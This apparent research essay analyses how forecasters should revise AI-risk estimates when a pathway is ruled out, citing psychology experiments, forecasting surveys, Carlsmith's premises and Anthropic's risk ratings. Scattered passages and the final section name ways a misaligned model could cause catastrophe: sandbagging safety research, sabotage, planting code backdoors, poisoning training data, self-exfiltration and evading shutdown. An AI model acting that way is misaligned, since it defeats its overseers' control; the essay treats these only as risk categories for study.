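Overestimating the individual pathways can make an unchanged estimate look right. Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk at 20% but, when asked about each pathway separately, gives 8% to deception, 8% to misuse, 7% to accidents and 5% to unlisted pathways, which add up to 28%. If evidence rules out deception, the remaining three add up to 20%, and the forecaster may see no reason to change the overall estimate. But if 20% was the right total and every pathway was too high by the same factor, deception should have been given only 5.7%, and the new estimate should be 15.2%.

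### What the habit does to a forecast

The original figures do add up to 20%. A forecaster who judges pathways one at a time sets deception to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. The overall estimate then depends on whether the forecaster adds up the entries again.

| Method after excluding A | Misuse | Accidents | Unlisted | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional updating | 5.4% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 13.0% |
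| Category-based updating | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| One at a time, then re-adding | 5% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| One at a time, keeping the old total | 5% | 4% | 3% | 20% |

Re-adding the remaining pathways gives the same 12% as plain subtraction, which is slightly too low. The error is much larger for a forecaster who starts at 90% and drops to 82% instead of 89.1%. Both estimates fall too far, so judging pathways one at a time doesn't have to cause under-revision.

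A forecaster under-revises only if they also leave the old total unchanged, which can look like category-based updating. Asking for their estimate of misuse would show which they had done. A forecaster who left the total unchanged would still say 5%, while one who updated by category would have raised it to 8.3%. The first has only failed to redo a sum and may accept the correction as soon as somebody points it out.

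### Why people keep pathways apart

People may learn to think this way. In *Taking Into Account the Strength of an Alternative Hypothesis*, McKenzie (1998) taught people to recognise two invented illnesses, puneria and zymosis. Some learned to distinguish patients with one illness from patients with the other. Others learned each illness on its own, by comparing patients who had it with patients who didn't. Everyone then judged new patients who had exactly one of the two illnesses.

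Coughing was equally common in both illnesses, so it couldn't help with the diagnosis. But someone who learned the illnesses separately may take a cough as a sign of both puneria and zymosis. McKenzie found that learning the illnesses separately tended to make people ignore or underweight the alternative, although a simple change in how he asked about their confidence made them consider it more.

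People who read AI risk research may also learn about each pathway separately. They can read about how to recognise a deceptive model and how to prevent misuse and not have to compare the two. They might then form an opinion on each without developing the habit of adjusting one in light of the other.

Judging pathways one at a time is often reasonable. Van Wallendael and Hastie point out that real situations seldom come with a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities. If misuse and accidents can both happen, evidence against one need not make the other more likely. Judging them separately also takes much less memory and calculation. In the running example, proportional updating raises the probability of misuse only from 5% to 5.4%. Ignoring that change makes very little difference, but forgetting to change the total is a serious mistake.

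Another shortcut is to think only about the most likely pathway. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) described a lake that had lost two kinds of animal. Either one species of snail had caused both losses, or two other species had caused one each. In the second experiment, the people who favoured the single species gave it a 66% chance on average and the pair 34%. They then estimated the chance that the lake had a growth of bacteria.

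When people read that the single species "usually" led to bacteria, instead of "occasionally", the average estimate rose from 60% to 71%. The same change for the pair had no effect, although these people had just given the pair a one-in-three chance. Weighting the pair by that chance should have raised their estimate by about five points. An effect that small is hard to detect in answers this scattered, but the first experiment gave the same result. When Johnson and colleagues supplied every probability as a number in a further experiment, people could do the calculation.

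A forecaster who thinks mainly about deception might react similarly. Excluding misuse should lower the overall estimate from 20% to 15.8%, but the forecaster might not change it at all, because the scenario they have in mind is still possible. Excluding deception would rule out that scenario, and the forecaster might then lower the estimate too far.

### Striking out and counting

Some people do adjust the probabilities of the other possibilities after one is ruled out, but they do it by counting. Fox and Levav (2004), in *Partition–Edit–Count*, propose that people approach probability puzzles by dividing the possibilities into equal cases, striking out those the new information excludes, and counting the rest.

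They tested this with a card game. An experimenter shuffled an ace and four other cards, dealt two to the participant and kept three. He then looked at his own hand and turned up zero, one or two cards that were not the ace. He could always find two such cards, so turning them up didn't change the chance that he had the ace, which stayed at 3 in 5. The 104 participants typically struck out the visible cards and counted the rest, answering 3/5 when he turned up no cards, 1/2 when he turned up one and 1/3 when he turned up two.

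A second version, with 126 people, made the cards harder to strike out. The experimenter either turned over two cards that were not the ace or only pointed to them. When he turned them over, 66% of people answered 1/3 and 8% gave the correct answer, 3/5. When he only pointed, 48% answered 1/3 and 26% gave 3/5.

Crossing out the excluded cases and counting the rest gives the right answer when all the cases start out equally likely and the evidence is equally probable under each remaining case. The exclusion rule works this way. The card players went wrong because the experimenter had chosen which cards to show. A safety team may likewise choose which clean result to publish.

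The method also fails when people count the wrong things. In another of Fox and Levav's examples, a university department is interviewing three job candidates, Ames, Boyd and Clark, in an arbitrary order. So far it has seen Ames and Clark, and it prefers Ames. People who strike out Clark and count the two who are left give Ames a 1/2 chance of being the best of the three. The correct answer is 2/3, because three of the six possible rankings put Ames above Clark, and Ames comes first in two of those three. Beating Clark is some evidence that Ames is strong, and counting candidates instead of rankings leaves that out.

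A forecaster who has never given the pathways separate probabilities might count entries in the same way. Four entries make up the 20%, so removing one would leave three-quarters of it, or 15%. If the list had split misuse into biological and cyber misuse, removing one of the five entries would leave 16%. Fox and Levav found that grouping the same events differently changed people's answers, but they tested people on puzzles, so it is a guess that forecasters count pathways this way.

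### Branches missing from the list

Counting also requires a complete list, and people are poor at noticing what a list leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) showed this with diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The chapter *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment again.

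Three groups of students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. One group saw the whole diagram, while the other two saw diagrams with three of the named branches missing. Everyone read in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students who saw the full diagram gave 7.8% to "all other problems" and a combined 39% to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students whose diagram left out those three branches should therefore have given about 46.8% to "all other problems". They gave it only about double the original 7.8%, and gave most of the 39% to the branches they could see.

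The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, however, reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely.

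Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations, and each would mean something different for lists of AI pathways:

- **Availability.** People can't easily think of causes that nobody has shown them. Forecasters would then need help in coming up with more pathways.
- **Ambiguity.** People may put a missing cause under a branch that is still there, such as counting a faulty starter as a battery problem. The "unlisted" entry would then be small partly because the named pathways had absorbed some of its contents.
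- **Credibility.** People may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. A low figure for "other" would then be a reasonable response to a list from a good source, but a risky one in a field where no source has a complete list.

The car question is about the cause of a failure that has already happened, so it fits an investigator's position better than a forecaster's. But in a second study, students also estimated how likely a car was to fail to start at all, and those who saw a shortened diagram gave a lower probability. Leaving branches off a list can therefore lower the overall estimate as well as distort how it is divided among causes.

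The 2020 poll of AI researchers also asked respondents to assume the outcome had already happened and judge its causes. Their median probability for "other scenarios" was 20%. If they behaved like the mechanics, they gave too little probability to the scenarios missing from the list, and a longer list would have shown this.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The theory starts from the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a description, called its support and written s:

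judged probability of A = s(A) / [s(A) + s(not A)]

The bias comes from the second term, "not A", which groups all the alternatives together. People usually give such a group less support than they would give its members in total if each were listed.

Suppose there are four equally likely suspects, each with a support of 1. When someone judges the first suspect, the other three should have a combined support of 3. If the person lumps them together as "one of the others" and gives that a support of only 2, the first suspect's judged probability is 1/3 instead of 1/4. The same happens for each suspect, so the four probabilities add up to 133%. With only two suspects, there are no others to lump together, and each gets 1/2. This would explain why estimates for pairs usually add up correctly and estimates for longer lists don't.

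Unpacking means breaking a description into parts. *Support Theory* reports that unpacking an event raises its judged probability and unpacking its alternatives lowers it. Tversky and Koehler also tested whether people give high estimates because a question about a particular event suggests that it is likely. They had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People knew the digit was arbitrary, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

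Evidence can increase the excess. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky found in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* that the total probability people assign to a set of competing hypotheses grows when the evidence fits those hypotheses better. News that AI systems have become much more capable fits deception, misuse and accidents alike. A forecaster who judges each one separately could raise all three estimates by more than the news justifies.

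Later work has challenged parts of the theory. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* questions what the results for pairs mean, since people may write down two numbers that add up to 100% because they know the rule, even though their feelings of certainty about the two events don't balance in the same way. Unpacking an event into examples can also make it seem less likely. Hadjichristidis and colleagues (1999) found that students thought death from a natural cause was more likely than death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Asthma and flu are weak examples of natural causes, and naming them seems to have drawn attention away from heart disease and cancer.

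A longer list of AI pathways won't always raise the overall estimate. Naming plausible ones probably will, but illustrating "accidents" with two far-fetched stories could make accidents seem less likely than the word alone would.

### Excluding a pathway from a short list

Forecasters who give too little probability to unlisted pathways usually give too much to the listed ones, so ruling out a listed pathway seems to matter more than it does.

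Suppose the running example describes the risk correctly, but another forecaster lists only deception and "everything else". "Everything else" now also covers misuse and accidents, so its probability should rise from 3% to 12%. If it only doubles, as "all other problems" roughly did in the car study, it reaches 6%. A forecaster committed to an overall estimate of 20% will then assign the remaining 14% to deception.

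| | Full list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 8% | 14% |
| Everything else | 12% | 6% |
| **Overall estimate** | **20%** | **20%** |
| **After excluding deception** | **13.0%** | **7.0%** |

Both forecasters apply the exclusion rule correctly, but the one with the short list lowers the estimate by 13 points instead of 7 and ends up at about half the right figure. If this forecaster had added up the total from its parts, 8% for deception and 6% for everything else, the estimate would have started at 14% and fallen to 6.5%. The fall in points would have been about right, but the estimate would have been too low both before and after.

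This error pushes estimates in the opposite direction from category-based updating, and it is harder to notice. When an estimate doesn't change, people may ask why the news made no difference, but a forecaster who drops from 20% to 7.0% seems to have taken the evidence seriously. The danger grows as a team works through its list, and once it has ruled out every named pathway, it may feel that no risk is left.

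Thinking of a new pathway can raise the estimate again. After excluding deception, a forecaster might identify another pathway and give it 3%. If it was already among the unlisted pathways, the forecaster should take that 3% from the probability assigned to them. But in an earlier murder-mystery study by Van Wallendael (1989), people often failed to adjust the existing suspects' probabilities when new suspects were added. A forecaster who does the same would go from 13% to 16%, and a second new pathway of the same size would bring the estimate to 19%. The increase could be an error or a fair correction of an original entry that was too small. To tell which, the forecaster has to ask whether the new pathway would have seemed to be included in the original 3% for unlisted pathways.

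### Strong and weak evidence

Psychologists have also studied how far people revise their beliefs when a problem has no pathways. *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (Edwards, 1968) describes an experiment with two bags of poker chips. One bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at between 70% and 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. They revise in the right direction but not far enough, which Edwards called conservatism.

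People revise their beliefs too little in some experiments and too much in others, so forecasters may not generally revise too little after an exclusion. To reconcile these results, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suggest that people usually know which way the evidence points but have only a vague sense of how strong it is. They therefore tend to revise by a middling amount, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. The researchers found this pattern in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets.

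Ruling out an 8% pathway is weak evidence about the overall risk. Deception is absent from 12 of the 20 futures with a failure and from all 80 without one, so the finding is 1.7 times as likely in a future without a failure as in one with a failure. A single red chip from Edwards's bags is stronger evidence, since it is 2.3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other. On this account, the forecaster in the running example would be more likely to end up below 13.0% than above it.

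Forecasters are more likely to revise too little when the excluded pathway accounts for most of the risk. If deception made up 18 of the 20 percentage points, ruling it out would be ten times as likely without a failure as with one, so the estimate should fall from 20% to 2.4%. Many people would probably lower theirs much less.

It is less clear how people respond to a finding that is strong evidence about one question and weak evidence about another. A perfect test settles whether deception will cause a failure, but it is much weaker evidence about whether any failure will occur. In the bag experiments, the chips are direct evidence on the question people have to answer. A forecaster also has to work out how the result for one pathway changes the total risk, and might treat the test result as equally strong evidence about the total or neglect it.

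## How forecasters of AI risk revise their estimates

The people in these experiments judged suspects, cars and poker chips. The Forecasting Research Institute has studied people who forecast AI risk itself, mostly by asking them how some future event would change their minds. It has also recorded how far their estimates moved over months of debate. Neither kind of evidence directly shows how forecasters revise their estimates when a pathway is ruled out, but together they give some idea.

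### Looking for warning signs

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would change people's estimates of AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The interviewee then named events that might happen first, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070, and estimated the probability of extinction if they did.

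The interviewers normally asked for signs of growing danger. They asked for signs of shrinking danger only occasionally, for instance when someone's estimate was already very high. The study therefore contains much more information about signs of growing danger than about signs of shrinking danger.

The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, estimating how likely the event in question was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Thirteen questions then went into a longer survey, in which the same eight people spent about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts also took part, but they answered only three or six questions each, so every question had four to six expert answers.

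On average, the experts put the chance of extinction at 16.8% and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. The researchers had chosen both groups partly for their views, so these averages don't represent experts or superforecasters in general.

### Value of information

To rank the questions, the researchers used a measure called value of information. It combines how far each possible answer would move a forecaster's estimate with how likely that answer is. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event in the question, then:

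value of information = P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a new probability p differs from an old one, q. It is zero if the answer does not change the estimate.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, use the same measure and give the example of a forecaster called Alice. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down, and her estimate would then rise to 28%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate has to be:

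(20% − 35% × 28%) / 65% = 15.7%

With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0080 if the event happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a value of 0.0045. Finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will occur would be worth 0.217 to Alice, so this question would give her about 2% of the most she could learn.

A perfect test for pathway A in the running example would be worth much more. It has an 8% chance of raising the estimate to 100% and a 92% chance of lowering it to 13.0%, so its value is 29% of the maximum. About nine-tenths of that value comes from the 8% chance that the test finds A will happen. A question can therefore score well because one answer would raise the estimate sharply, even if the other would barely change it.

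The superforecasters' top-ranked question with a 2030 deadline was whether AI systems would cut large numbers of people off from their money, from voting or from moving freely. It ranked first mainly because of one forecaster, who thought the event only 0.5% likely but would have raised their estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

### When the warning sign doesn't appear

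In the main survey, McCaslin and colleagues used forecasters' other answers to calculate what their estimates would be if an event did not happen, as in Alice's case, rather than asking them directly. The calculation uses the formula for excluding a condition, because a warning sign usually isn't itself a catastrophe.

One of the experts' more informative questions was whether developers would have to shut down or destroy an expensive AI by 2050 because it had started to seek power, for example by hacking or hoarding resources. The experts gave this a 54% chance on average. Their estimates of the chance of extinction would rise from about 17% to 24% if it happened (1.4 times the original estimate) and fall to about 10% if it didn't (0.6 times).

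A separate survey did ask seven superforecasters about signs that don't appear. It combined four events:

- AI cuts many people off from money, voting or movement by 2030.
- Experts conclude by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction are feasible and will be fairly cheap to make.
- AI kills more than a million people by 2050 and the world's response is inadequate.
- Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050.

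Each superforecaster estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of these four events, and the probability of extinction given each combination. Their overall estimates of extinction risk averaged 0.94%. That average would fall to about 0.3% if none of the four events happened and rise to about 10% if all four did.

Rosenberg and colleagues collected similar figures in 2023 from 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. All the events have a deadline of 2030.

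| Event | Worried group: chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens | If it doesn't | Sceptics: chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI that has sought power | 30% | 30% | 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
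| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

In most of these rows, the unlikely answer would move the estimate much further than the likely one. Any consistent forecaster's answers have this pattern, because the current estimate is an average of the two possible future ones, weighted by their probabilities. So:

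fall if C doesn't happen = rise if C happens × P(C) / [1 − P(C)]

A sceptic who gives the first event a 1% chance of happening by 2030, and who would raise their risk estimate from 0.10% to 1.0% if it did, should lower that estimate by only about 0.009 percentage points if it doesn't. The change is small because they already expected the event not to happen.

On the question closest to pathway A, by contrast, the experts in *Conditional Trees* gave a 66% chance that, by 2030, a costly incident would lead developers or other experts to conclude that a leading company's AI had behaved deceptively. Because they expected such an incident, it would have raised their risk estimates by a factor of only 1.1. Its absence would have surprised them more, and their average answers imply that it would have lowered their estimate from 16.8% to about 13.5%.

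That last figure is rough, since group averages don't have to fit a formula that applies to each person. The method fails badly on the superforecasters' answers about AI cutting people off from money and voting. On average, they gave the event a 16% chance and would have multiplied their estimates of extinction by 13.4 if it happened. Multiplying the two implies that the futures where the event happens contain more than twice the total risk, which no individual could consistently believe. Most of the 13.4 comes from one person, who would have gone from 0.1% to 10%.

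### Why a missing sign is weaker than an exclusion

When forecasters rule out pathway A, they eliminate every future in which A causes a failure. If they only observe that a warning sign is missing, some of those futures remain possible, because a catastrophe can happen without the sign.

The experts thought there was a 46% chance that developers would not have to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050, and that in that case the extinction risk would be 0.6 times its current level. Since 46% × 0.6 is about 28%, more than a quarter of the extinction risk they saw was in futures without such a shutdown by 2050. In those futures, people might misuse an AI that does not seek power, a power-seeking AI might hide its aims until nobody could stop it, or an AI might start seeking power only after 2050.

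The deadlines matter most for the questions about 2030, because a catastrophe could still happen in the following 70 years. Rosenberg and colleagues give this as one possible reason why none of their short-term questions explained much of the disagreement between the two groups.

In the running example, suppose developers would catch a deceptive model in the act and report it by 2030 in half of the futures that fail through A and in 5% of all other futures. If 2030 comes without a report, 4 of the 8 failures through A are still possible, along with 95% of everything else. The missing report works like a negative result from a test that detects A only half the time, so the overall estimate falls from 20% to about 17%, compared with 13.0% after a full exclusion.

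Forecasters can also explain the same absence in different ways. *Conditional Trees* asked how they would revise their estimates if, by 2070, there was still no AI that was both highly capable and shown to be aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend. The experts would have multiplied their estimates by 1.5, and the superforecasters would have multiplied theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence as a sign that highly capable AI didn't exist. The experts may have pictured a world full of capable AI that nobody had managed to align.

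Forecasters sometimes raise their estimates when an event does not happen, even if the event would have been harmful. The worried group's estimate would rise to 32.4% if the named safety researchers did not become more optimistic. It would also be higher if AI did not kill growing numbers of people by 2030 than if it did, probably because deaths on that scale would push governments to act.

### How far estimates moved in debate

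All these figures describe revisions that forecasters said they would make. The institute has also watched people debate AI risk and recorded their estimates before and after.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, who worked in teams and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For the broader category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, neither group persuaded the other much, even though the two often agreed about short-term developments in AI.

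Some readers thought the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, so the institute ran the adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023 with the 22 people whose answers appear in the table. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups debated online and on video calls, and afterwards each could summarise the other's arguments well.

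| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Nobody had ruled out a pathway, although under the exclusion rule, evidence ruling out one with a probability of about 6% would lower an estimate from 25% to 20%. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful about regulation or other political responses, and one of these lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

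A fifth participant moved some probability from an existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that didn't meet the question's definition of one, which required an event to wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of collapse for at least a million years. This person's estimate fell partly because some of the risk had shifted to outcomes the question didn't cover. A forecaster who reports a lower number after an exclusion should check whether it fell for the same reason. The sixth participant gave no reason.

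The researchers thought misunderstanding was unlikely to be the main reason the groups failed to converge, because participants could summarise each other's views well. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much either. One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5.

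The worried group and the sceptics agreed more about the distant future. When asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group thought more about what had happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived.

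These debates took place before several years of rapid progress in AI, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The institute's 2026 panel gave median risk estimates of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Different people answered in 2022, so comparing these figures with that year's 12% doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The two 2026 figures do imply a large revision, since a forecaster who starts at 6%, halfway between them, would lower the estimate to 2% on learning that progress will be slow.

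### Chains of premises and lists of pathways

The two sides in the 2023 debate also disagreed about the structure of the risk. Sceptics described extinction as the end of a long series of steps. One wrote that "failure to achieve any of these steps will cause extinction to be highly improbable." Some of the worried participants replied that survival also depends on many things all going right.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021, contains the best-known step-by-step estimate. He assigns a probability to each of six premises about what will happen by 2070, assuming each time that the earlier premises are true.

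| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and acts on its own becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
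| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10% in 2022.

The 5% estimate is the product of its premises' probabilities, so rejecting one premise completely reduces the estimate to zero, and halving any one probability halves it. With a list of separate pathways, rejecting one leaves all the others. If humanity faces ten independent dangers and has a 97% chance of avoiding each, it has a 26% chance of falling to at least one. Removing one danger lowers that only to 24%. The same good news could therefore remove nearly all the risk that a sceptic sees and hardly change a worried forecaster's estimate, and both could be updating correctly.

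Rejecting a premise rules out only the pathway that depends on it. Carlsmith says that a catastrophe can happen even if some of his six premises are false. For example, a careless company could release a power-seeking system even if safe ones were easy to build, and the premises don't cover people who deliberately use AI to do harm. A forecaster who rejects a premise and then reports a total risk of zero leaves out the risk from these other pathways.

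In the running example, a forecaster could have reached the 8% for pathway A through a chain like Carlsmith's. Rejecting any premise in the chain removes A, but the forecaster also has to check how it affects the other 12 points. Suppose the kind of AI described in the first premise is never built in 35 of the 100 futures, and misuse of weaker systems causes a failure in only 2 of those. Learning that nobody will build it would lower the overall estimate to 2/35, or 5.7%, compared with 13.0% from excluding A alone. Learning instead that safe systems are easy to build would also remove A, but it might do little to stop people misusing them.

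### What forecasters say and what they do

The institute's researchers calculated the figures for missing warning signs from each forecaster's other answers, in a way that made each person's estimates balance. The figures therefore show how far a forecaster should move, given those answers, and the balance is not evidence that AI forecasters revise correctly. A forecaster who would actually stay at 20% after an exclusion would look just as consistent in these tables as one who would move to 13.0%.

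McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often struggled to be consistent at first and gave answers in which extinction together with a warning sign was more likely than extinction alone. The survey software detected this and asked them to try again. In the survey with 16 combinations, the form showed people the overall estimate their answers implied. Forecasters don't have these checks when they revise their estimates in response to real news.

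The answers were also unstable. The eight superforecasters had given one-minute forecasts on most of the questions about two months before the longer survey. For questions with a 2030 deadline, the values of information in the two rounds were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Everyone who answered in the first round had treated a question about AI revenue as having no information value, yet it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. For later deadlines the correlation was 0.99, but probably because one person gave an extreme answer both times.

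The participants in the adversarial collaboration also answered two slightly different versions of the question about AI evading shutdown, spending about ten minutes on one and about an hour on the other. In the quick version, the worried group's median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 20% if AI evaded shutdown and 12% if it didn't, a gap of eight points. In the slower version, they were 25% and 22.8%, a gap of about two points.

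Even a stable answer may not predict what a forecaster will do later. Someone who imagines an AI resisting shutdown has to guess the details. A worried forecaster might picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a minor case that only just meets the definition. If an incident occurs, both will know the details and may react differently from how they expected. The same applies if no incident has occurred by 2030, because forecasters will then know whether AI was tested thoroughly and whether it became much more capable.

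*Conditional Trees* contains one small observation of forecasters revising their estimates. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the seven superforecasters in the survey of combinations raised their overall estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs. The researchers suggest that recent events or thinking through the scenarios may have caused the increases. The second explanation would fit support theory, which holds that people judge an outcome more likely when somebody spells out the ways it could happen.

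CruxBench, a benchmark from September 2026, comes closer to observing revisions. It measures how prices in prediction markets move around the time a sub-question is answered. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. They are responding to real news, and nobody prompts them to be consistent.

It is still difficult to judge whether a price change is too large or too small, because traders may have anticipated the result. Suppose a market starts at 20% for a serious failure, and early results lower the probability of A from 8% to 0.8%. The price should then fall to 13.7%, and a final result that rules out A should lower it by only another 0.7 points. Anyone who looked only at that last change could wrongly conclude that the market had underreacted.

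To judge whether a price moved by the right amount, we also need an independent estimate of where it should have gone. If the sub-question is about a pathway, we can calculate that estimate from the two earlier prices using the exclusion rule. If it is about a warning sign, we also need to know what traders thought the risk would be without the sign, which we can't work out from the two prices. Other news on the same day can also move the price. For human extinction, the price is a poor guide because nobody could collect on a winning bet.

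Many such price movements together could reveal a bias that a single one can't. If markets regularly react too little, prices should tend to keep moving in the same direction after the answer is known. But a few attentive traders can correct a market price even if most people's estimates don't change.

McCaslin and colleagues propose a more direct check on individuals. Once the answers to the 2030 questions are known, researchers could ask the same forecasters for new estimates of extinction risk and compare them with what their earlier answers implied. Because several answers will arrive at about the same time, researchers would need to ask forecasters how much each one changed their estimates.

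## How AI developers revise their overall risk ratings

An AI company has to reassess risk whenever it releases a more capable model, while a forecaster can leave an estimate unchanged for years. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its reasoning and gives its conclusions in words instead of percentages. In August 2026, it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The test results alone don't explain the change, because Anthropic's newest models did better than earlier ones on most of its alignment tests.

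### Thresholds and overall ratings

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic reports whether a new model has crossed certain capability thresholds and how much risk it poses. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of tests of the model Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the February 2026 version of the policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments.

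The table compares the conclusions of Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026).

| Question | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Can it significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons? (CB-1) | Treated as yes | Treated as yes |
| Can it replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones? (CB-2) | No | No |
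| Can it automate AI research or dramatically speed it up? | No | No |
| How high is the risk from misalignment? | Very low | Low |

Each "no" is a judgment based on mixed evidence. On automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, the strongest Claude model in that field. Anthropic still ranked it lower, partly because of a small trial in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to produce 30 protein designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one of its two attempts and none in the other. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't run such experiments at scale. It excluded Opus 5.5 from CB-2 because several weaknesses of an earlier model remained, and that reason will no longer apply once a model overcomes them.

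A model would cross the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically sped up AI progress. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 doesn't cross it, mainly because staff who used the model extensively didn't find it close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic's internal measures also showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI.

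Anthropic used to have firmer evidence from a set of "rule-out" tasks. A model that failed them probably lacked the skills needed to speed up research. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them. The blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 5* that the company is now going on "vibes" and shows no sign of fixing the problem.

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this rating and cites significant problems with the report's analytical rigour.

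### From pathways to one rating

Anthropic's February risk report assesses eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The model could:

- hold back its effort across safety research in general;
- sabotage particular safety research;
- leave backdoors in code for later misaligned models;
- poison the training data of later models;
- copy itself out of the company and operate on its own;
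- keep running inside the company without permission;
- sabotage research at other large AI developers;
- sabotage decisions in major governments.

A ninth heading covers "other pathways", like the unlisted entry in the running example.

Most of these aren't strictly pathways, because a model could do them without causing a catastrophe. A forecaster who rules one out therefore needs the formula for excluding a condition. They also overlap, since a model that had copied itself out of the company might then sabotage research elsewhere.

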